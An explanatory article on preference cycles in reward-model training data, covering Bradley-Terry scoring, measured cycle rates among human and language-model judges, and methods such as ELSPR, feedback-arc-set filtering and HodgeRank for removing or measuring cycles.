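# Does removing or down-weighting preference cycles before training make reward models better calibrated and more transferable?

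## What is a preference cycle, and why would it matter to a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like a response to a prompt. Developers of chat assistants use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. They also use reward models on their own to pick the best of several candidate responses. Developers need reward models because many requests, such as a request for a clear explanation, have no answer that a program can check.

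Reward models learn from comparisons in which an annotator, either a person or another language model, reads several responses to one prompt and marks which are better. Sometimes these judgments form a preference cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Statisticians call such comparisons intransitive. One proposal, cycle filtering, is to delete comparisons before training until few or no cycles remain. A milder version, cycle reweighting, keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight. *ELSPR* (2025) filters by turning cyclic sets of judgments into consistent orders and keeping only the training data that agrees with those orders. The question is whether training on the filtered or reweighted data gives a reward model more trustworthy probabilities and better performance on new data.

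### From comparisons to scores

The best-known recipe is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts. To save time, they had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, from best to worst. A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36.

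Other collectors ask about one pair at a time. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, shows several such interfaces. Anthropic's early one used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, allows ties. Almost everyone then reduces the result to pairs of one "chosen" and one "rejected" response.

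To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, a prediction that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 0 gives 0.50. Only the gap matters. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, points out, so a single score means nothing in isolation.

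Training adjusts the network to make this loss small, on average, over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

When a reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences and warns that the result is a proxy, not an absolute measurement.

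Disagreement about a single pair doesn't harm the Bradley-Terry model. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the loss for that pair is lowest at a reward gap of about 1, which is the right answer. The 27 dissenting labels keep the gap from growing further. Cycles are a different problem because they involve several pairs at once.

### Why single numbers cannot fit a circle

A preference graph for one prompt has a point for each response and an arrow for each comparison, drawn from the winner to the loser. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

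A preference cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three annotators compare three answers to a medical question. The first cares most about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares about clarity and ranks them B, C, A. The third wants brevity and ranks them C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

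To match all three majorities, a reward model's scores would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$. Together these imply $r_A > r_A$, which is impossible, so the scores must fail to match at least one majority, however large the network is. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, when no pair is tied, scores that respect every majority exist if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. It also shows that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, provided annotators compared every pair.

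A calibrated model has to get the probabilities right, not just the order. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact condition for this. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the data only if the log odds of the comparisons (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) sum to zero around every closed loop, taken in a consistent direction. In the medical example, each log odds is log 2, or 0.69, and the sum is 2.08, so Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce the data.

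The sum can also be nonzero when the graph has no cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C 69% of the time. If the true figure is 55%, the majority preferences all agree with the order A, B, C, but no set of scores fits all three rates. Xing constructs a case in which every majority favors the better response, but the fitted scores rank B above A even though A is better. Cycle filtering would leave that dataset unchanged because it has no cycles, so it addresses only part of the mismatch between comparisons and scores.

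### Which datasets can contain a cycle

Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. The graph for such a prompt has two points and one arrow, so it cannot contain a cycle. Two annotators may disagree about the pair, but this does not count as a cycle because the usual definition of a preference graph allows at most one arrow between any two points. Removing or down-weighting cycles would therefore leave these datasets unchanged.

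A preference cycle requires at least three responses and comparisons that link them in a loop. If annotators compared A with B and B with C but never C with A, these responses cannot form a cycle. One person's ranking cannot contain a cycle either, so the 36 comparisons from an InstructGPT contractor's ranking of nine responses were always consistent with one another. Cycles can arise only when annotators judge each pair separately or when a dataset pools rankings from several people.

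Whether cycles can appear in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, depends on how its ratings are processed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the dataset as having four responses per prompt, each rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Comparing responses on different qualities can produce cycles. Adding each response's ratings into one total prevents them, as does keeping only one high-rated and one low-rated response per prompt.

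### Scalar reward models and generative judges

The models discussed so far are scalar reward models, which give each response one number. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single score. A generative judge is instead a language model that reads the prompt and two responses together and writes a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning. Its training raises the probability of the label, "A" or "B", that matches the human choice.

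A generative judge's verdicts don't have to be consistent with each other, so they can form cycles. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included a step to repair these cycles before turning a judge's verdicts into rewards. They also trained one model of each kind on the same data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge ranked responses clearly better on two benchmarks, but most of its advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

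A researcher who filters the training data of a generative judge can count the cycles in its verdicts before and after, and report a drop as a success. A scalar reward model produces no cycles either before or after filtering, and neither would a model that gave every response a random score. The case for filtering a scalar model's training data therefore has to rest on accuracy (how often the chosen response gets the higher score on comparisons held out from training), calibration and transfer.

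### Calibration and transfer

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people agree with them. Among all the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance, people should prefer that response about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, for which *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for evaluating reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the standard approximation. Sort the predictions into M bins by predicted probability and compute

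$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|f_m - \bar{p}_m\bigr|$$

where n is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin m, $\bar{p}_m$ their average predicted probability and $f_m$ the observed frequency.

Suppose that on 600 test pairs, a reward model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer the response it scores higher, and they do so on 80% of the pairs. On another 400 pairs, it predicts a 60% chance, and people prefer that response on 60%. Weighting each gap by its share of the pairs gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both directions, as A against B and as B against A. Otherwise, in a file that always lists the chosen response first, the observed frequency of people preferring the first response would be 100% in every bin.

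A reward model can be well or badly calibrated regardless of its accuracy. Tripling all of a model's scores leaves its rankings, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but turns a prediction of 73% into one of 95%. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair, so its calibration error is exactly zero when each pair is counted in both orders, even though it is useless for ranking responses. A claim that filtering improves calibration therefore needs an accuracy figure alongside it.

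Transfer is how well a model performs on prompts, responses and annotators other than those it learned from. Ouyang and colleagues tested transfer to new annotators with scalar reward models. They split their labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. This 2.8-point drop is small, and the labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

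Transfer across benchmarks looks worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench, then the standard test, did not reliably score higher on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. If filtering improves a model's score on one benchmark, that is therefore weak evidence that it will improve scores on others. These comparisons also measure performance rather than calibration, and a model could become poorly calibrated on new data while still ranking responses tolerably well.

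### Noise or information

Advocates of filtering expect cycles to be mistakes. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) describes them as contradictions that destabilize training, and reports that removing them improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. It infers that most cycles are noise. In *Voting with the Graph* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycles in 5–9% of evaluations by language-model judges. They also treat cycles as random measurement error, though their theory assumes that one correct ranking exists.

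Better results after filtering are fairly weak evidence that the removed comparisons were noise, since deleting correct but confusing comparisons might help some tasks too. Filtering also can't catch every mistake. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and an annotator gets one comparison wrong. Reversing A and C creates a cycle, but reversing A and B, or B and C, creates a different consistent order. A lone error between neighbors in the ranking therefore never shows up as a cycle, and annotators probably err most often on neighbors.

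The rival expectation is that cycles carry information about close pairs and about contested ones, where competent annotators or reasonable criteria disagree. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built such cycles out of UltraFeedback by judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. Sensible criteria can therefore produce a cycle, but the researchers switched the criterion themselves, so the result doesn't show that cycles in ordinary datasets arise this way.

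Xing's account falls between the two. Annotators can disagree about a pair because the responses are close in value, or because an important difference is hard to notice in the time available. This uneven attention can produce cycles even when what people value isn't circular. Xing found a larger cyclic component in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would explain. Those votes compare whole language models across many prompts, so they are indirect evidence about responses to a single prompt.

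The two expectations differ most on calibration. If cycles are noise, deleting them removes wrong labels and should move the model's probabilities closer to the true frequencies. If cycles record real disagreement, deleting them hides the split among annotators and should make the model overconfident on those pairs. Accuracy is a poor way to distinguish these cases because, on a pair that divides people 52 to 48, a model that picks the minority side is only four percentage points less accurate than one that picks the majority side.

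## How common are cycles, and are they errors or real preferences?

Published cycle rates for language-model judges range from about 5% to 68%, largely because researchers count different things. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues had five generative judges compare four responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. After they dropped ties, about 8% of comparisons, the share of prompts with at least one cycle (the Cycle Incidence Rate) ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

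*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* also counts graphs with at least one cycle, but each graph has ten responses. With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of the graphs for HumanEval (programming problems) and 38% of the graphs for MATH (mathematics problems) contained a cycle.

The highest figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, comes from *ELSPR* and is a share of responses, not of prompts. A response counts if it belongs to a cyclic group, in which a chain of verdicts leads from any response to any other and back. One wrong verdict can raise this share sharply. Suppose a judge compares every pair among ten clearly ordered responses and makes one mistake, ranking the worst above the best. This creates a loop through all ten responses, so they all count, although 44 of the 45 verdicts are correct.

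*ELSPR* also handles ties differently. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and if its two verdicts conflict, *ELSPR* draws arrows in both directions. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The judge picks A over C both times, but on the two closer pairs it picks whichever response comes first. The arrows then lead from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, so all three responses count as cyclic. Liu and colleagues drop ties, which would leave only the arrow from A to C and no cycle.

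Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) counted cycles among triples of answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of comparisons between long answers to questions. The cycle rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The count excludes triples in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons, because no third verdict could then complete a cycle. This makes the rates higher than they would be over all triples.

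All these figures describe the verdicts of generative judges, not scalar reward models.

### What chance alone would produce

A judge that flips a coin for each pair produces a cycle in 25% of triples of responses, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. With four responses, there are 64 possible sets of verdicts and 24 match a ranking, so the other 62.5% contain a cycle. With ten responses, a cycle is almost certain.

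A more realistic baseline is a judge that knows the true order, A, B, C, but gets each verdict wrong with probability e. A cycle arises in two ways. The judge can get only A against C wrong, which has probability e(1−e)², or it can get the other two pairs wrong and A against C right, which has probability e²(1−e). Together these give

$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

When 10% of verdicts are wrong (e = 0.1), 9% of triples are cyclic even though the true preferences contain no cycle. The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. When Liu and colleagues simulated graphs of 8 to 12 responses at the same error rate, 94.7% of the graphs contained a cycle.

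Extending the calculation to sets of four and ten puts the published rates on a common scale:

| Judge | Published rate | What it counts | Coin-flipping judge | Error rate that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0% | Sets of four with a cycle | 62.5% | About 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | Sets of four with a cycle | 62.5% | About 3% |
| GPT-4o, MATH | 38% | Sets of ten with a cycle | Almost 100% | About 1% |
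| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 64% | Sets of ten with a cycle | Almost 100% | About 3% |
| GPT-4o, long answers | 4.7% | Cyclic triples | At least 25% | At most 5% |
| Gemini 2.5, long answers | 15.3% | Cyclic triples | At least 25% | At most 19% |

The last column assumes one verdict per pair, no ties and the same chance of error on every pair. Judges probably err more on close pairs, so its figures are not estimates of any judge's real error rate. They do show that raw cycle rates are misleading when sets differ in size, since 64% among sets of ten and 8.2% among sets of four both correspond to an error rate of about 3%.

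A low cycle rate is also weak evidence of accuracy. In Jahan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on about 31% of pairs. If those disagreements were all independent errors, around 21% of triples would be cyclic, far more than the 4.7% they found. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably consistent from pair to pair. For example, where GPT-4o and the human differed, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

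### Rates among human annotators

Cycle rates for human judgments are much scarcer. *LFQA-HP-1M* has 1.3 million human comparisons, but more than 95% of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the answer with the higher vote score counts as preferred. Comparisons derived from scores can't form cycles, and Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for the language models.

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sampled sets of five summaries from Summarize from Feedback, a dataset of human comparisons, and found cycles in only 1.6% of them. But fully comparing five summaries takes ten comparisons, and the dataset averages 6.29 per source text, so the missing comparisons hide cycles. Flipping 10% of the labels at random raised the cycle rate to just 12.4%, whereas a 10% error rate would produce cycles in about 45% of fully compared sets of five.

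Agreement between annotators gives another rough estimate of how common cycles are. If two annotators share a true order and each errs with probability e, they disagree on 2e(1−e) of pairs, which is twice the expected rate of cyclic triples. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If a different labeler had judged each pair in a triple, and if all their disagreement were error, about 14% of triples would be cyclic. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and it is doubtful that all the disagreement was error.

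Individual annotators are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined annotators' scores in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently. These inconsistencies are between prompts, so they aren't preference cycles, but they suggest that human judgments are noisy enough to create some.

### Where cycles come from

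Some cycles are certainly mistakes. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked language models about facts that have a true order, such as which of two events came first. They fitted an order to each model's answers, then divided the number of answers that contradicted it by the number of pairs. For GPT-4o, the result was 1.1% on a set of recent items and 13.7% on a set of ancient ones. For Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, it was between 24% and 27% on all three sets of dates.

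**Close pairs and forced choices.** Cycles are more common among items of similar quality, according to earlier work that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews. An experiment in *Voting with the Graph* is consistent with this pattern. Liu and colleagues gave the same judge two sets of instructions that were nearly identical except for the rule on ties. When the judge was told to find a winner whenever possible, 5.7% of prompts had a cycle. When it was told to declare a tie in any case of doubt, the rate fell to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 82.0% to 76.8%.

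Many judges show **position bias**, favoring a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had models compare pairs of answers from four-option multiple-choice questions. Swapping the order of the two answers changed GPT-4o's choice in about a third of the pairs. Half of the possible pairs contain two wrong answers, so there was often no correct answer to choose.

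Position bias can create cycles or hide them. If a judge always picks the first response it reads and the order is random for each pair, its verdicts are coin flips and 25% of triples are cyclic. If A always comes before B and C, and B before C, the same judge ranks them A, B, C every time and looks consistent. *Aligning with Logic* also uses a single presentation order to build its graphs. Mistral-7B's verdicts were free of cycles in 95.1% of sets of five summaries, but only 59.9% of its verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped.

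A judge who weighs different qualities in different comparisons can produce cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* built cycles this way from UltraFeedback, in four sets of 216 to 363 examples. In *Aligning with Logic*, having Gemma-2-9B reason in writing before it answered lowered the share of summary sets it judged without cycles from 94.8% to 74.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning brings in different standards for different pairs, although it could also just add randomness.

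Pooling judgments from several annotators can produce a cycle even when none of them makes a mistake, as the majority vote on the medical answers did. If three annotators each ranked three responses at random, a majority vote would produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. The kind of disagreement that makes this possible is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgments per pair, even after setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Pooling can also produce a cycle without a vote. If each pair goes to one of the three medical annotators at random, the judgments form a cycle a third of the time, more often than if each judgment were a coin flip.

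### Do individual people have circular preferences?

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) is the classic evidence that real preferences can form cycles. Tversky had people choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries from a series in which each lottery had slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Between neighbors, some people ignored the small difference in odds and took the larger prize. Between the two ends of the series, where the difference in odds was large, the same people took the better odds. Each choice looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle. An annotator could create a similar cycle by choosing the better-written response when two responses differ slightly in accuracy, but the more accurate one when the difference is large.

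People don't always make the same choice when given the same options again, so Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also pick A over C at least half the time. Several people violated it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that such violations don't establish circular preferences. Suppose one person switches among the three annotators' rankings from the medical example as their mood changes, holding each ranking equally often. They would pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. That violates weak stochastic transitivity, yet the person has a consistent order at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found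 that data from many of the studies are compatible with mixtures of consistent orders, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences was lacking.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasted models in which a person draws a new preference order for each choice with models in which preferences stay fixed for a while and people make random errors in reporting them. *Risky Decision Making* (2016) reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not reproduce the original pattern, and that few participants behaved as theories of intransitive choice predict. However, Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues (2020) reviewed six replications and found that many individuals did violate weak stochastic transitivity, in ways predicted by a model in which people compare options along separate dimensions.

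These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a mixture of consistent preference orders can produce the violations that Ranyard and colleagues count. It seems likely that some people make cyclic choices in tasks designed to elicit them, but that this is not typical. Choices between lotteries are also only indirect evidence about judgments of text, which involve trading off many more qualities.

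### How repeated judgments can separate noise from a stable cycle

With one judgment per pair, a cycle caused by annotator error looks the same as one that reflects a real preference. If 9% of triples in a dataset are cyclic, the annotators could share a consistent order and misjudge each pair 10% of the time, or they could make no errors and have circular preferences on 9% of triples. Both explanations imply the same cycle rate, so collecting more triples wouldn't show which is right.

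Judging each pair several times distinguishes errors from real preferences. If errors are independent and occur less than half the time, the majority verdict becomes more likely to match the true preference as judgments are added. With a 10% error rate, taking the majority of three judgments cuts the share of cyclic triples from 9% to 2.7%, and using five cuts it to 0.8%. A cycle that reflects a stable preference would remain.

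A persistent majority cycle could still come from a person shifting among consistent orders, as in Regenwetter and colleagues' account, but only if the cycle is weak enough. Any consistent order agrees with at most two of the three choices in "A over B, B over C, C over A", so the frequencies of those choices can't add up to more than 2 under any mixture of consistent orders. If someone makes each choice 80% of the time, the frequencies add up to 2.4, which no such mixture can produce.

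The repetitions have to be informative. A language model run at temperature zero, which minimizes randomness, tends to repeat its answers, including its mistakes. Jahan and colleagues took the majority of three runs at this setting, which probably removed little noise. Researchers also need to swap the order of the responses. If a prompt always lists A before B, B before C, and C before A, a judge that always picks the first response will produce the same cycle every time. With human annotators, researchers need to know who made each judgment, because pooling can produce a majority cycle even when each annotator is consistent.

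*Aligning with Logic* comes closest to this test. Liu and colleagues sampled ten verdicts per comparison from each of several judges and measured how often the verdicts matched the majority. Judges with more consistent verdicts also produced fewer cycles on all three tasks. This is decent evidence that random variation explains much of the difference in cycle rates between judges, but it doesn't show whether any particular cycle would reappear if the comparisons were repeated.

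### The assumption of a true ranking

Most papers that describe cycles as noise assume that a true ranking exists. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* makes this assumption explicit by modeling each judge's preferences as a true, cycle-free graph with some arrows flipped at random. It proves that combining enough of these judges' graphs recovers the true one with high probability. The theorem is useful where the assumption holds, but it isn't evidence that real cycles are rare, because it assumes there are none.

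The simulations in *Voting with the Graph* have the same limitation. About 85% of the comparisons the filter removed were errors, but Liu and colleagues generated the data from a true ranking plus random mistakes, so every cycle had to contain at least one error.

Several of these papers concede that preferences may not follow a single consistent order. *ELSPR* says that open-ended tasks "inherently lack a universally accepted preference order" and cites agreement between human annotators as low as 65.7%, but it still treats the comparisons behind cycles as low-quality data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* calls human preferences "often intransitive and context-dependent", but its pipeline corrects or down-weights cycle-forming labels that contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments.

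In an appendix, *Voting with the Graph* gives the fullest acknowledgment that "real-world preferences can exhibit legitimate intransitivity" and that filtering may then remove valid preferences. Liu and colleagues suggest telling such cases from noise by comparing several judges and by looking for the same circular pattern across many prompts, but they leave both to future work.

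## How are cycles found, removed or down-weighted?

To see how the main methods differ, suppose a judge compares each pair of four responses to one prompt, with these results: A beats B, A beats C, B beats C, B beats D, C beats D, and D beats A. The first five results agree with the order A, B, C, D. The last contradicts it and creates three cycles: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. A and B each win two of their three comparisons, while C and D each win one.

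In the papers that proposed the methods below, researchers used them to rank items, to compute rewards for chat models, or to prepare training data for chat models and generative judges. They did not train scalar reward models on the cleaned comparisons.

### Finding the cyclic groups

Both *ELSPR* and *Voting with the Graph* use Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm to look for cycles. It follows the arrows from response to response, numbers each response on arrival, and notes whether a path leads back to a response with a lower number. Starting from A, it goes to B, then C, then D, whose arrow leads back to A. Every response can therefore reach every other, so all four form one cyclic group. Without the verdict that D beats A, no path would lead back, and each response would be its own group.

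The search is fast because its running time grows linearly with the number of responses plus the number of comparisons. It finds the group but doesn't identify which of the six comparisons conflicts with the others. The methods below differ mainly in how they identify it.

### Deleting as few comparisons as possible

A feedback arc set is a set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycles. The smallest one here contains only "D beats A", because no other comparison is in all three cycles. Removing it leaves five comparisons that fit the order A, B, C, D.

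Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues therefore use a greedy shortcut that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It builds an order one response at a time:

1. Any response with no losses among those remaining goes to the front.
2. Any response with no wins among those remaining goes to the back.
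3. If there is neither, the response with the most wins minus losses takes the next place at the front.

The filter then deletes every comparison in which a later response beat an earlier one.

In the example, A and B tie at the start, each with one more win than losses. If the algorithm picks A first, it can order the other three without further ties, and the filter deletes only "D beats A". If it picks B first, the remaining items A, C and D form a cycle with one win each, so another tie-break is needed. Whichever item comes next, the filter deletes two comparisons. For example, if C is next, the order is B, C, D, A, and the filter deletes "A beats B" and "A beats C" but keeps "D beats A".

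Tie-breaks like this can change the result a lot. Liu and colleagues use the cleaned graph to reward a chat model during reinforcement learning. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the surviving comparisons. With the same six verdicts, A, B, C and D get 2, 1, −1 and −2 under the lucky tie-break, but −1, 2, 0 and −1 under the order B, C, D, A, which moves A from first to joint last.

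Most preference data doesn't require taking this risk. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, and a computer can check them all. Even for ten responses, dynamic programming needs only several thousand steps to find the smallest set of comparisons to remove. The problem is hard only for graphs much larger than those in typical preference datasets.

Weights on the arrows also reduce the number of ties. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pool several judges and weight each arrow by its vote margin in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, also titled *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. They then use the same greedy method to look for the deletion with the lowest total weight. Suppose three judges are unanimous on every pair, except that A beats B and A beats C by only two votes to one. Deleting "D beats A" now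 removes a total weight of 3, while deleting the two narrow verdicts removes 2. The lowest-weight deletion therefore keeps "D beats A" and puts A last.

### Rebuilding the group from win counts

*ELSPR* processes the whole cyclic group at once. It counts each response's wins, then relabels the comparisons inside the group so that the response with more wins is preferred and responses with equal wins tie. It keeps only the original comparisons that match the new labels.

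In the example, the redrawn graph has A and B tied, C and D tied, and A and B each beating both C and D. The rule removes "D beats A" because it contradicts this graph, and "A beats B" and "C beats D" because the graph has ties there. It keeps three comparisons: "A beats C", "B beats C" and "B beats D". Removing the smallest feedback arc set would leave five.

The two methods differ more on a plain cycle of three. Each response has one win, so all three tie and the *ELSPR* rule deletes all three comparisons. The greedy method deletes only one, but the choice is arbitrary because nothing in the graph shows which comparison is wrong. The *ELSPR* rule avoids that guess but discards more data. *ELSPR* trained generative judges on the comparisons that were left, about 80% of the training data across its five datasets.

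### Reversing the contradictory comparison

Changing "D beats A" to "A beats D" would also break every cycle and would keep all six comparisons. But no judge gave the new label. If the original verdict was right, reversing it replaces a correct label with a wrong one, while deleting it only removes the correct label.

*ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) starts from this idea but does not train on the reversed comparisons. A chat model compares its own responses and gives each verdict a probability. The algorithm links all the responses using the most confident verdicts, then finds less confident ones that would close a cycle. It trains the model on the other comparisons in those cycles with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Zhang and colleagues expect this training to help the model reverse the contradictory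 verdicts by itself.

The example has no probabilities, so suppose the judge's verdicts, from most to least confident, are: A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, A beats C, B beats D, D beats A. The algorithm trains on the first three, which link all four responses in a chain. It skips "A beats C" and "B beats D" because the chain already implies them, and "D beats A" because it contradicts the chain. The *ELSPR* rule also keeps three comparisons, but only "B beats C" is in both sets.

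This method does nearly the opposite of filtering, because it excludes comparisons that lie in no cycle. A prompt with a perfectly consistent graph therefore contributes no training data. The method also depends heavily on the probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody has scientifically validated the assumption that more confident preferences are more reliable.

### Generating new pairs from a ranking

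In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues replace the comparisons instead of filtering them. Their procedure, REPAIR, scores each response by its win-loss rate (wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons). It then ranks the responses by this rate and generates every comparison the ranking implies, except for pairs whose order is unknown.

A and B both have a rate of 1/3, and C and D both have −1/3. If tied responses count as unordered, REPAIR produces four pairs: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. Three of these are the pairs that *ELSPR* keeps. The other, A over D, reverses the judge's verdict, so REPAIR does train on reversed labels.

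The procedure adds more pairs where comparisons are sparse. It infers these pairs from the estimated ranking, so they contain no new human judgments. Liu and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in Summarize from Feedback to simulate noise, then applied the procedure, which increased the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900. They trained a generative judge on the resulting data.

REPAIR can also discard comparisons when there is no cycle. Suppose a judge compares only neighboring responses and finds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. The win-loss rates for A through D are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so REPAIR ties B and C and loses the result that B beats C. Liu and colleagues describe this weakness and report trying two other ranking methods, Elo ratings (the system used in chess) and the Bradley-Terry model. Both can use such chains, but Elo ratings depend on the order in which the comparisons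 arrive, and Bradley-Terry tends to separate responses that should tie.

### Measuring the cyclic part by least squares

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, offer a way to measure inconsistency without deleting anything. Their method, HodgeRank, finds the scores whose differences come closest to the comparisons:

$$\min_{s} \sum_{i \text{ beats } j} \bigl(s_i - s_j - 1\bigr)^2$$

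Here each win counts as a target gap of 1 between the two responses' scores. When a judge has compared every pair once, the best-fitting score for a response is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. A and B therefore score 0.25, and C and D score −0.25. The residual of a comparison is the target gap minus the fitted gap. For "D beats A", the target gap is 1 and the fitted gap is −0.5, so the residual is 1.5, the largest of the six.

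The table shows what each method does with the six comparisons if the smallest deletion gets a lucky tie-break and the confidence-based method uses the order of confidence given above.

| Comparison | Cycles containing it | Smallest deletion | Win-count rule | Confidence-based selection | New pairs from a ranking | Least-squares residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 2 | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops | 1.0 |
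| A beats C | 1 | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | 0.5 |
| B beats C | 1 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | 0.5 |
| B beats D | 1 | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | 0.5 |
| C beats D | 2 | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Drops | 1.0 |
| D beats A | 3 | Drops | Drops | Drops | Reverses | 1.5 |

The Hodge decomposition splits the comparisons into a consistent part, which the scores reproduce exactly, and two inconsistent parts, local cycles and longer cycles. Local cycles run through three responses that the judge has compared with one another. Longer cycles run around gaps where comparisons are missing. The three parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes sum to the squared size of the original comparisons. In the example, the consistent part contributes 1 to the total of 6, local cycles contribute 5 and longer cycles contribute 0.

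The longer-cycle part is always zero when the judge has compared every pair. If the judge had skipped A against C and B against D, the other four verdicts would form a loop with no triangle inside it. All four scores would then be 0, and the whole dataset would be one longer cycle.

When inconsistency is mostly local, Jiang and colleagues interpret the ranking as reliable on a coarse scale but not a fine one. For example, food tasters' preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all the tasters prefer truffles to hot dogs.

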